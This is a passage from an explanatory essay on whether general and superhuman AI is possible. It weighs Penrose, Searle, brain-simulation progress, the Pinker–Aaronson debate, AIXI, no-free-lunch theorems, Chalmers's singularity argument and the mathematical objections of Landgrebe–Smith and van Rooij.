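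Penrose argued that mathematical understanding is not computable, and that the brain must therefore use physics that isn't computable either. His reasoning was roughly that if a program captured all the reasoning by which mathematicians establish what is true, and they knew the program was sound, meaning that it never proves anything false, then they could construct its Gödel statement and see that it is true. The program could not prove that statement, so it would not capture all their reasoning, which contradicts the assumption.

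Most logicians who have written on the argument reject it, usually because it requires the mathematicians to know that the program is sound. A program equivalent to a mathematician might be far too complicated for anyone to check, and it might not be sound, since mathematicians make mistakes. Turing had already remarked in 1947 that such theorems do not establish a limit on how intelligent a machine can be if it is not assumed to be infallible.

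Ordinary quantum effects in the brain would not be enough for Penrose, because a quantum computer could simulate them. He needs new physics, and he looked for it in how a quantum system settles into a definite state. He proposed that gravity causes this after a time of about ħ/E, where E is the gravitational energy of the difference between the alternative states. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that it happens in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the brain's warmth would destroy the necessary quantum states within 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas neurons take at least a thousandth of a second to do anything. Hameroff and two colleagues replied with a figure of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still less than a thousandth of a second. No experiment has found uncomputable physics in a brain or anywhere else. Deutsch wrote in his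 2012 essay that he and most researchers in quantum computation think such physics is an implausible explanation of what brains can do, but he did not give the reasons.

Even if Penrose is right that the brain uses uncomputable physics, a program could match a person's answers to any finite set of questions by storing them in a list. Only an infinite set of questions can be uncomputable. There are about 10⁴⁴³¹ possible pages of 3,000 characters drawn from 30 symbols, which is a finite number, so there is a program that replies to every one of them as a given person would. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine of this sort in 1981. Nobody could build it, since the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Uncomputable physics might therefore let a 1.4-kilogram brain do what an ordinary computer could do only if it were impossibly large.

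That would count against AGI on ordinary computers, but it would not rule out AGI altogether, because engineers might build a device that used the same physics as the brain. Penrose himself allowed for this. Conscious Entities suggests that Deutsch's universality may not be necessary, since if a brain can do something, it is natural to suppose that some machine can.

### Searle and the difference between simulating and having a mind

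John Searle's objection to AI is about whether programs understand, not how well they can perform, though he is often listed among those who think AI impossible. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions, and the man follows the rules and returns answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a program only manipulates symbols by their shape.

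Searle (2002), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a lecture from around 1990, separates three questions that people tend to run together:

| Question | Searle's answer |
|---|---|
| Is the mind a computer program? | No, by the argument from the Chinese room |
| Is the brain a digital computer? | Nobody could discover that it is, because something counts as a computer only when an observer treats its states as symbols |
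| Can a digital computer simulate the brain's operations? | Obviously yes, as it can simulate the weather |

The argument from the brain depends only on the last of these, and Searle agrees with Deutsch on it. He may agree too readily. He says the answer follows from Church's thesis if the brain can be described precisely enough as a set of steps, but whether it can is part of the dispute.

Searle's comparison with the weather brings out a real difference between physical effects, which a simulation does not reproduce, and information, which it can. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, but a simulated calculator gives the right answer to a real sum. A proof, a diagnosis or a plan for a flood barrier is also information, so builders could build a barrier from a simulated engineer's drawings whether or not anything in the computer had understood them.

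Searle's objection therefore doesn't limit what a machine can do. It could matter a great deal for how people ought to treat such a machine, but AGI, as the term is used here, depends only on what a system can do. The objection would affect capability only if some tasks were impossible without real understanding. In that case the man in the room would give poor answers, but Searle assumes that he gives good ones.

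### How far brain simulation has come

Neuroscientists are a long way from simulating a human brain. Attempts to simulate a brain usually start with a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. To make one, neuroscientists cut the tissue into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each cell from one picture to the next.

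| Tissue | Neurons | Synapses | Map published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans*, whole animal | 302 | About 7,000 | 1986 |
| Fruit fly larva, brain | 3,016 | 548,000 | 2023 |
| Adult female fruit fly, brain | 139,255 | About 50 million | 2024 |
| Mouse visual cortex, about one cubic millimetre | About 84,000 | 523 million | 2025 |
| Human, whole brain | About 86 billion | Perhaps 10¹⁴ or more | None |

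In 2025, researchers also released a map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons. The mouse map is less complete than the fly maps because software traced most of its cells, and people have corrected only some of the tracings.

A team from Harvard and Google published a map of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex in 2024, and the images took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). A whole human brain is about 1.2 million times larger, so images of it at the same resolution would take up about 1.7 million petabytes.

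A connectome is also not enough to simulate a brain. Biologists have had a map of the roundworm's wiring for forty years, but nobody has yet made a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. The map shows which neurons touch but not how strongly each one affects the next. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and watched how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals did not spread as expected from the wiring alone, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch.

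Modeling the fruit fly's brain has gone better. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a model of the whole adult brain from its connectome and from predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. They treated every neuron as the same simple device, which keeps a running total of its inputs that decays over time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. They confirmed some of its predictions in living flies by activating the neurons with light.

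A fly's brain contains something like 10¹⁹ atoms, and the model leaves out nearly everything about them. Modeling feeding, at least, turned out not to require particle-by-particle detail. But the model doesn't learn, and its success with a few reflexes is weak evidence about whether a similarly simplified model could do a task like chemistry homework.

The largest simulations are based on less biological data. In 2025, a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions ran a model of a whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. No one has a connectome of a whole mouse cortex, so they wired the model from data about cell types and the connections between regions. The run showed that a computer can run a simulation of that size, but nobody has shown that the simulation can do anything a mouse can.

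Landgrebe and Smith's complaint about missing models fairly describes brain simulation today. If copying a brain were the only way to build an AGI, nobody could say whether or when engineers would succeed.

### What the argument leaves open

Human brains show that the laws of physics allow matter to be generally intelligent. A computer could probably be generally intelligent too, but this is less certain because it depends on the brain not using any physics that a computer can't simulate.

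None of this shows how to build a general intelligence. Deutsch argued in a 2012 essay that because humans have general intelligence and chimpanzees don't, the information for it must lie in the relatively few differences between their DNA, so the answer "cannot be all that difficult". The two genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, which would fit in a file of about 9 megabytes. But those letters work only with the rest of the genome, in a growing body, so they are more like a small change to an enormous program that nobody can read. A short answer can also be hard to find, as with a 32-byte encryption key that nobody could guess.

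The argument also doesn't show that superhuman intelligence is possible. Its premises could all be true even if the human brain were the most intelligent thing that physics allows.

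## A simulated Einstein and whether AI could exceed human intelligence

An exact simulation of a brain would be only as intelligent as the person it copied. In 2022, Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debated whether machines could exceed human intelligence. Pinker doubts that "general" intelligence is a coherent notion. Aaronson, a computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, published both sides on his blog in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), shortly before he began a year at OpenAI.

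### Pinker's gadgets

Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. For example, a basketball strategy that is clever under professional rules can be stupid under college rules, and it is stupid under either if the player wants to lose. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. On this view, a chess program and a translation program are different mechanisms, and nobody can make a superintelligence by increasing a quantity they share. Pinker accepted that machines can beat people at particular tasks, but he expected "just better and better gadgets".

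Andrew Gauthier, a reader of the blog, found a weak step in this argument. The basketball example shows that a strategy works only under certain rules, but a player can read the new rules and change strategy. The player can also learn to drive or look after a baby. General intelligence usually means the ability to come up with suitable strategies, and Pinker's example doesn't show that each set of rules requires a different ability.

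### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson had no definition of superintelligence either, so he offered an example of a machine that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If a computer can simulate a brain, such a machine is possible in principle, and its speed would be well within physical limits. He then added simulations of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, all equally fast and able to work with thousands of copies of themselves, and asked whether ordinary people would have much intellectual work left to do.

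Aaronson didn't expect anyone to build AI by simulating Einstein. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that cost will limit any attempt to copy human thought in silicon, and points out that people can already make a human in nine months. He has a point with current chips. If a detailed brain simulation takes 10²² operations a second, running one a thousand times faster than life would take ten billion H100 processors, which would use about twice as much electricity as the world generates. But Aaronson's example is still consistent with physics, which is all it has to be.

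Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein did badly in quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he proposed a world government to remove the threat of war. Few people would be impressed by a machine that gave such advice in seconds. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superiority in practically every field, so a fast simulation of Einstein would not meet it.

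Aaronson's larger cast of simulated minds covers more fields, but Bostrom ruled out groups, partly because they are too slow for a real-time conversation. The simulation's speed would help with that, since a group given a minute to answer a question would have almost seventeen hours to agree on a response.

Pinker also argued that speed hardly helps in the search for scientific theories, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. Suppose a theory takes n binary digits to write down, and a scientist has to try all 2ⁿ possibilities. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, a scientist who could search all theories of 50 digits could, with a thousandfold speed-up, search all those of about 60. That would not help if the true theory had 500. According to Pinker, the skill that matters is looking only where the truth is likely to be.

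Aaronson called this a "switcheroo". Einstein didn't find relativity by trying every theory, and a simulation of him would have his talent for shortcuts before anyone sped it up. Aaronson had chosen not to imagine a better searcher than Einstein because he didn't want to assume anything that might be impossible. He is right on this point, because the thought experiment starts with a great scientist, and the exponential is a good reason to doubt that speed could turn a poor scientist into a great one.

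It is harder to say how much more Einstein would have discovered. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who joined the discussion, imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwin, and expected thousands of mediocre papers. The AI researcher Toby Walsh had similarly argued that a fast-thinking dog still wouldn't play chess. Yampolskiy (2017) answered in *The Singularity May Be Near* that a dog with thousands of years to learn might play quite well, though he admitted this was speculation.

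Davis thought a sped-up Einstein would have written his 1905 papers in a day and finished general relativity within a week, but that nobody could be confident about what would come next. The real Einstein's career supports this doubt, since he spent much of his last thirty years on a unified field theory that never worked. Aaronson conceded that a thousand more years might not have helped, but thought it radical to assume this by default. A population of fast minds is more likely to keep making discoveries than a single one, because some of them can abandon an idea that its inventor won't. The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks that even simulated people of average ability would speed up scientific discovery if they outnumbered real people and thought faster.

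Experiments are a more stubborn obstacle. To a mind running a thousand times faster than ours, a one-day experiment would seem to last nearly three years, and a five-year clinical trial would seem to last five thousand. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody can work out how cells age by reading all the existing papers and thinking hard. A formula that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law gives the size of the effect. If a fraction p of a project's time goes on thinking and the rest on experiments, making the thinking a thousand times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of:

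S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/1000)

A project that is half thinking goes only about twice as fast. One that is 90 per cent thinking goes about ten times as fast, and one that is 99 per cent thinking goes about 91 times as fast.

So Pinker was right that speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold. This limits how quickly a superhuman AI could make discoveries, but it doesn't show that such an AI is impossible. The limit also matters much less in subjects such as mathematics. Even in physics, some discoveries were delayed because no one had thought of them. Another of Aaronson's readers, Mateus Araújo, argued that the theories on which Einstein built special relativity were in place by 1862, 43 years before he published it.

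### Superpowers and perpetual motion

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a number called g. After the first exchange, the writer Sarah Constantin asked why g could not extend well beyond the human range. Pinker answered a month later, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, that g is like a magazine's overall rating for cars. Cars with powerful engines may also have good sound systems, but the rating doesn't explain how a car works, and engineers can't use it to design a better one. He added that simple programs had beaten people at parts of IQ tests, such as recalling strings of digits, since the 1970s, and that this would not help anyone cure cancer.

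Pinker then compared superintelligence with Superman's powers. Anyone can define "superpower" with examples such as flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength, and would recognise it on sight, but no single physiology produces all of these. Engineers have built machines that fly and machines that detect X-rays, each with its own technology. Pinker also listed the perpetual motion machine and the square circle as things that people can define but aren't "coherent in the sense of being physically realizable".

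Aaronson replied that this confuses incoherence with physical impossibility. He calls something coherent if people could recognise it when they saw it. A square circle is incoherent by this test, whereas a perpetual motion machine is coherent but physically impossible. A wheel that drove a millstone for ever without fuel would give out more energy than it took in, which would violate the conservation of energy. If superintelligence is also coherent, the remaining question is whether physics allows it. Pinker named no physical law that it would break, so his comparison with perpetual motion assumes that superintelligence is impossible without showing it.

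A sceptic can still be right that something is impossible before anyone knows the law that rules it out. The Academy of Sciences in Paris stopped examining proposals for perpetual motion machines in 1775, some seventy years before physicists established the general law of conservation of energy. But the academicians already had a theory of levers, weights and pulleys in which such machines fail, and nobody has an equivalent theory of minds.

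The comparison with Superman is better because it doesn't depend on a law of physics. It would count against superhuman AI if one mechanism had to produce all of the AI's abilities, but Bostrom's definition doesn't require that. A system made of a thousand specialised parts would qualify if together they outperformed the best people in practically every field. Aaronson also pointed out that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have ridiculed the idea of a single device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations.

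Pinker answered that imagination is a poor guide to what engineers will build. People in the 1960s expected nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which are physically possible but would be very hard to make and hardly worth having. He asked who would pay for a machine that does everything, when it is hard enough to make one that drives a car. This is a reason to doubt that anyone will build a superhuman AI, but it doesn't show that building one is impossible.

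### Universal intelligence and AIXI

Pinker had also complained that no logician had ever outlined a normative model of general intelligence, meaning an account of what ideally intelligent behaviour would be. In fact there was one. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This is close to Pinker's own definition, except that it asks about many environments instead of one. Shane Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. He and Marcus Hutter turned the definition into a formula:

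Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. It can describe a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. In a game of guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads, the observation is how they land and the reward is the money won.
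- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in binary digits of the shortest program that describes it. A very short program can print a trillion zeros, whereas a trillion random digits almost certainly have no short program.
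- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra digit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment ten digits more complex counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter base this on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next. Few people would expect 58, although a more complicated formula fits these numbers and gives that result.

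Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score. It collects a large reward in one fairly complex environment and almost nothing elsewhere. A simple program that remembers which actions have led to rewards would score higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had devised earlier. At each turn, AIXI would:

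1. consider every environment in E that is consistent with what has happened so far;
2. weight each one by its simplicity and by how well it predicted those events;
3. calculate the reward to expect from each possible action, looking ahead through all possible futures;
4. take the action with the highest expected reward.

Nobody can build AIXI, because a program that computed K could also be used to predict whether any given program will ever stop, which is impossible. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) states that a computer can calculate the measure only "asymptotically", so a practical test has to use an approximation. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* argues that even a superintelligent machine could not compute an uncomputable function. Even if someone supplied the values of K, searching all possible futures would take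 far too long.

A definition of perfect behaviour therefore doesn't tell us how to build a system that achieves it. "Look ahead to the end of every possible game and choose the best move" defines perfect chess, but there are more possible games than atoms in the observable universe. The programmers whose program beat the world champion had to find ways to ignore most of them. AIXI considers every possibility, so it doesn't help us work out what to ignore, which is what makes intelligence hard to build.

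AIXI also doesn't show that any buildable machine could surpass people, or how well a machine of realistic size could do. A finite table of prepared actions could get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, because an agent collects nearly all of its expected reward in a finite number of turns. The limit on the scores of agents that a computer could run is therefore no lower than AIXI's score. But such a table could be as impossibly large as the list of answers in Ned Block's imaginary machine, and there is no general method for filling it in.

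Some researchers also dispute the measure itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to weight those environments. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen language can make AIXI behave terribly, for example by making it expect that any departure from a fixed routine would end its rewards forever. Pinker could reasonably argue that this is the wrong model, but he couldn't reasonably claim that nobody has proposed one.

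### No free lunch

Pinker's view that there are many intelligences resembles a mathematical result. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For example, suppose each of three closed boxes may contain a prize, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. Whatever a searcher has found so far, the next box has a prize in half of the remaining arrangements. Opening two boxes therefore finds at least one prize in six of the eight arrangements, however the searcher chooses them.

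In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, used the theorem against the idea of an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. He argued that intelligence makes sense only in relation to particular problems. In *Quickies*, Aaronson replied that the theorem shows only that nobody can beat brute-force search on random problems, and implies nothing useful about the limits of AI.

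Real environments have patterns, such as fruit growing on trees and objects falling the same way every day. The theorem averages almost entirely over arrangements with little or no pattern. A thousand boxes have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ arrangements, and fewer than one in 10³⁰ of them has a description shorter than 900 binary digits. A searcher who exploits the patterns in real environments will do better than one who doesn't, and will do worse only on problems that hardly ever arise. Legg and Hutter make a similar reply, since their measure gives more weight to simple environments. The theorem also applies to people, so if it prevented AI from outperforming people, it would also prevent people from outperforming lizards.

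The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, on his blog The Intrinsic Perspective, accepts that the theorem depends on its assumptions, but proposes a broader principle that improving a mind at one thing makes it worse at others. He compares a superintelligence to something evolution has never produced, an organism that withstands heat better than bacteria from deep-sea vents and also hunts better than a pack of orcas.

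*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post replying to Hoel and Kelly, points out that human mental abilities mostly rise and fall together, which is the pattern that g describes. If every gain in one ability meant a loss in another, people who did well on one test would tend to do badly on the rest. A machine might also avoid some trade-offs by switching between ways of thinking to suit the task. In a later note, Hoel acknowledged that single AI systems now do well at many tasks. He expects to see human-level general AI in his lifetime but still thinks superintelligence is impossible.

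### Whether people are near the ceiling

Kelly thinks intelligence has many dimensions, rather than being a ladder with mice near the bottom and Einstein near the top. He therefore thinks "smarter than humans" means nothing. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but nobody thinks squirrels are smarter than people.

He may well be right that intelligence has many dimensions, but people can still compare things that have many dimensions. A car that is faster, safer, cheaper and more comfortable than another is better, however much weight a buyer gives to each quality. Similarly, an AI that did better than the best people at nearly every kind of thinking would be superhuman, even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale.

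Kelly doubts that anyone could build such an AI, because engineers cannot optimise everything at once. He points out that after two hundred years of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task that person does. But a computer can store both a chess program and a translation program and run whichever it needs, whereas a crane can't easily double as a sewing machine. Kelly is probably right that specialised systems will beat a general one at their own tasks, but a superhuman AI only has to beat people, who are generalists too.

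Kelly also asks how anyone knows that the limit of intelligence lies above us: "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He argues that every other physical quantity is finite, so intelligence should be too. It probably is, but that doesn't mean humans have reached the limit. Speed also has a limit, and aeroplanes fly much faster than people can run. Kelly concedes that he could be wrong.

Some evidence suggests that biology limits human intelligence. Aaronson lists constraints on the brain unrelated to thinking: a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and an adult's body has to carry the brain and supply it with energy. The brain is about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest. The *Organic lunches* post adds that smaller neurons packed more closely seem to help with complex thinking, but that human neurons are already close to the size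 at which random electrical noise would make them misfire. Evolution also selected brains for surviving and reproducing in social groups, not for mathematics or physics. A computer in a warehouse can be as large as its owners can afford, use megawatts of power and work on physics all the time.

With these restrictions, the human brain is very unlikely to be the most intelligent thing physics allows. That is a good reason to think Kelly's ceiling is higher than the human level, though it doesn't show how much higher or how to reach it. Size alone is not enough, since an African elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's.

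### Chalmers's argument

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, made this into a formal argument, where "AI" means AI at the human level:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is far more intelligent still.
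4. Therefore there will be AI++.

The philosopher David Chalmers added the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to design others, such as a war or a decision to stop.

Support for the second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers thinks that if they train it by machine learning, they could probably improve the learning method soon afterwards and train a better one. A simulated brain would give them fewer ways to improve it. They could run it faster, as in Aaronson's example, without knowing how to make it wiser.

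The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Walsh objected that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) objected that if the reasoning were right, the explosion should already have happened.

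The rate at which the gains shrink makes an enormous difference. Suppose, purely for illustration, that intelligence had a score, that the best person scored 100, and that the first AI+ scored 110:

| Gain in each generation | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent of the current score | The score passes 1,000 after 25 generations |
| Half the previous gain (10, 5, 2.5 and so on) | The score never reaches 120 |
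| 10 points divided by the generation's number (10, 5, 3.3 and so on) | The score has no limit but takes 12,367 generations to reach 200 |

The last row uses a series that Yampolskiy offers as proof that diminishing returns need not impose a limit. He is right, but at one generation a year, the series would take more than twelve thousand years to double the human score. If gains shrank as they do in the middle row, machines would become somewhat more intelligent than any person but would not reach superintelligence unless people or the machines found another way to improve them.

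## Two arguments that mathematics rules out general AI

No known law of physics forbids superhuman general AI, but some researchers claim that mathematics does. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody could ever write a program for it, because intelligence comes from systems that mathematics can't adequately model. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five co-authors accept that such a program could exist, but argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that learning it from data would take an astronomical amount of time.

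### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Landgrebe is a doctor and biochemist who runs an AI software company, and Smith is a philosopher. Their book impressed the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), who called its main argument original in a review. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, set the argument out at length. They restated it in a second edition in 2025 and in a paper in October 2026. It runs roughly as follows:

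1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, and mathematics can model them only partially.
3. A computer can only carry out mathematical models.
4. Therefore no computer program can reproduce human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system "complex" if it evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. A mechanical watch is complicated, but explicit equations describe what it does, so they would call it a "logic system". They say faster computers wouldn't help with complex systems, because the computers would still lack a model to run.

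### Ergodicity and Peters's gamble

A process is ergodic if one history, followed for long enough, has the same average as all possible histories taken together. For a quantity X that varies over time:

(1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T grows

The left side is the average of X along a single history of length T, and E[X] is the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith's example is a bottle of water in perfect equilibrium. Each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so watching one molecule for long enough would show the same spread of positions as a snapshot of them all. In a non-ergodic process the two averages can differ, and the average along one history can depend on how that history began.

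They take a second example from the physicist Ole Peters. A player stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. A player who starts with £100 has four equally likely results after two tosses:

| Tosses | Wealth |
|---|---|
| Heads, heads | £225 |
| Heads, tails | £90 |
| Tails, heads | £90 |
| Tails, tails | £36 |

The average is £110.25, a gain of 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. Yet three of the four results leave the player worse off. Over many rounds, a typical player gets about as many heads as tails, so wealth changes by a factor of √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949 a round, a loss of about 5 per cent.

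The gap widens quickly. After 100 rounds the average is about £13,150, but a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 pence. About 86 per cent of players have lost money. More than half of the expected total money belongs to the roughly one player in 62,000 who threw at least 71 heads. An adviser who looked only at the average over all players would recommend the bet, even though it ruins nearly everyone who keeps making it.

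### From the gamble to machine learning

Landgrebe and Smith see a related danger in supervised learning, in which a program adjusts itself to match examples with known answers. Training makes the program's average error on those examples as small as possible:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the program, xᵢ is one of n inputs, yᵢ is the right answer and ℓ measures the error. The developers want a low average error on the cases that arise in use, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]. Statistical theory links this average to the average error on the training examples if both sets of cases come from the same distribution, so that each kind of case is as likely in use as in training. If situations arise that the training didn't cover, a low training error no longer guarantees a low error in use. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a program meant to match human intelligence will always face such situations,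 because people and their surroundings keep producing ones that no earlier sample represents.

However, non-ergodicity and a mismatch between training and use can each occur without the other. Suppose there are two kinds of coin, one that lands heads nine times in ten and one that lands heads once in ten, and that everyone picks a coin at random and keeps it. Over time each person sees 90 or 10 per cent heads, but the average over all people is 50 per cent, so the process is non-ergodic. A program could still learn from other people's tosses how to work out a new person's coin from the first dozen tosses, and then predict the rest with about 90 per cent accuracy. Conversely, a program trained on photographs taken in summer may fail in winter, although the seasons repeat every year.

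Non-ergodicity does not prevent anyone from acting well either. In Peters's gamble, a player who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each time multiplies their wealth by 1.125 or 0.9, so it typically grows by about 0.6 per cent a round. After 100 rounds the typical player has £186, instead of the 52 pence they would have if they staked everything each time. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is easy to model, but they say that real complex systems are not like it. They may be right, but then the difficulty comes from something other than non-ergodicity, such as rules that nobody knows or that keep changing.

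The mismatch is the more serious problem, and it does happen. It removes the guarantee that a program will succeed, but it doesn't make failure certain. Suppose two programs learn addition from sums of up to three digits. One memorises every sum, while the other learns to add column by column and carry. Both get perfect training scores, so the scores don't show which is which. Given two forty-digit numbers, the first program fails and the second gets the right answer. A program's success in a new situation depends on whether it has learned something that still works there.

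To get from "no guarantee" to "impossible", Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that too little carries over from old situations to new ones, but a great deal usually does. In January 2020 hardly any doctor had treated Covid-19, but doctors already knew how to give oxygen and isolate patients. Their training hadn't guaranteed that any of this would work on a new disease. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that past experience never logically guarantees anything about the future, and people manage without that guarantee.

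In 1989, George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and two colleagues proved that a neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as anyone likes. Some opponents of Landgrebe and Smith go too far in inferring from this that a large enough network could behave intelligently. As Landgrebe and Smith reply, the theorem shows only that suitable settings for the network exist, not that training would find them. They also object that the theorem assumes a fixed function, whereas intelligent behaviour keeps changing. This objection is less convincing, because a changing response can be a fixed function of a longer input. The right answer to "What day is it?" changes every day, but a fixed rule can work it out from the date.

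### How brains cope

Brains face the same unpredictable world with finite experience. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to cope with such a world unprepared. They follow the philosopher Max Scheler, who held that an animal or person behaves intelligently when it suddenly does something appropriate in a new kind of situation, without trial and error. The definition doesn't explain how brains manage this, but it implies that a physical system can do well in an environment that nobody can model.

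They would say that a brain has an advantage because it doesn't need a mathematical model, while a computer has only mathematical models to work with. But the argument uses "model" in two senses. In premise 3, a model is any mathematics that a program carries out. In premise 2, it is a description of a whole complex system that is good enough to reproduce the system's behaviour. A thermostat has a model in the first sense, because it follows a rule such as turning on the heating below 19 degrees. It has no model of the weather in the second sense, but with a big enough boiler it will keep a house warm through the coldest winter on record, because it responds to the temperature as it changes.

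The thermostat shows that a machine can sometimes act well in a complex system without modelling all of it, though it doesn't show that a machine could hold a conversation, which is much harder than heating a house. Landgrebe and Smith think intelligence is different because it requires the whole system to function, and they point out that brain disease and intoxication impair it. These impairments are good evidence that human intelligence depends on the affected parts of the brain, but they don't give much reason to think that every intelligent system needs those parts. Similarly, kidney failure makes people ill, but a dialysis machine can clean their blood without reproducing a kidney.

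In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) argue that a machine can at best partially emulate the mind, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. The comparison doesn't help their case much, because a computer forecast leaves out nearly everything about the atmosphere but still predicts next Tuesday's rain far better than a person looking at the sky. An incomplete model can therefore be superhuman at a particular task. Whether a collection of incomplete models could be superhuman at nearly everything is still an open question.

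In the second edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith add the argument that no suitable training data could ever exist for practical skills that people use without conscious thought. But a robot can collect data by practising a skill such as riding a bicycle, since its sensors record what happens each time it falls off, even though a written description of how to ride is a poor substitute for practice.

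In the 2026 paper they ask whether learning systems could stay reliable while circumstances keep changing, and write that they "remain confident" that the answer is no. They also predict that machines will fail tests on genuinely new data. Such tests could be evidence against particular machines, but a claim about every machine anyone could build needs a proof, and they don't have one for this step.

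### Van Rooij and colleagues' proof

The argument from intractability comes with a formal proof. Van Rooij and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person must exist. They then argue:

1. To build human-like AI by machine learning, an engineer has to find such a program from examples of human behaviour.
2. No method can do this in a feasible amount of time, even with perfect data.
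3. Therefore nobody will build human-like AI this way in practice.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she has time for. Each consists of a situation s, written as a string of n binary digits, and something b that a person does in that situation. The examples come from a distribution D. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set of things that a person might do in situation s. Dr Ingenia also has a limit, K, on the length of program that she can store. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than K, for which:

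Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction on the right is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random. If there are four possible behaviours and a person might show only one of them, this rate is 25 per cent. Dr Ingenia has to find, with probability at least δ(n), a program that beats chance by ε(n). Both numbers can be tiny, as long as they don't fall below 1/nᵈ for some fixed d as n becomes large. With situations of 1,000 digits and d = 2, beating chance by one in a million would be enough.

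The conditions are meant to be generous. The examples contain no errors, a suitable program certainly exists, and Dr Ingenia may use any method of learning, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is infeasible for her, it must be even harder for real engineers with messy data from the internet.

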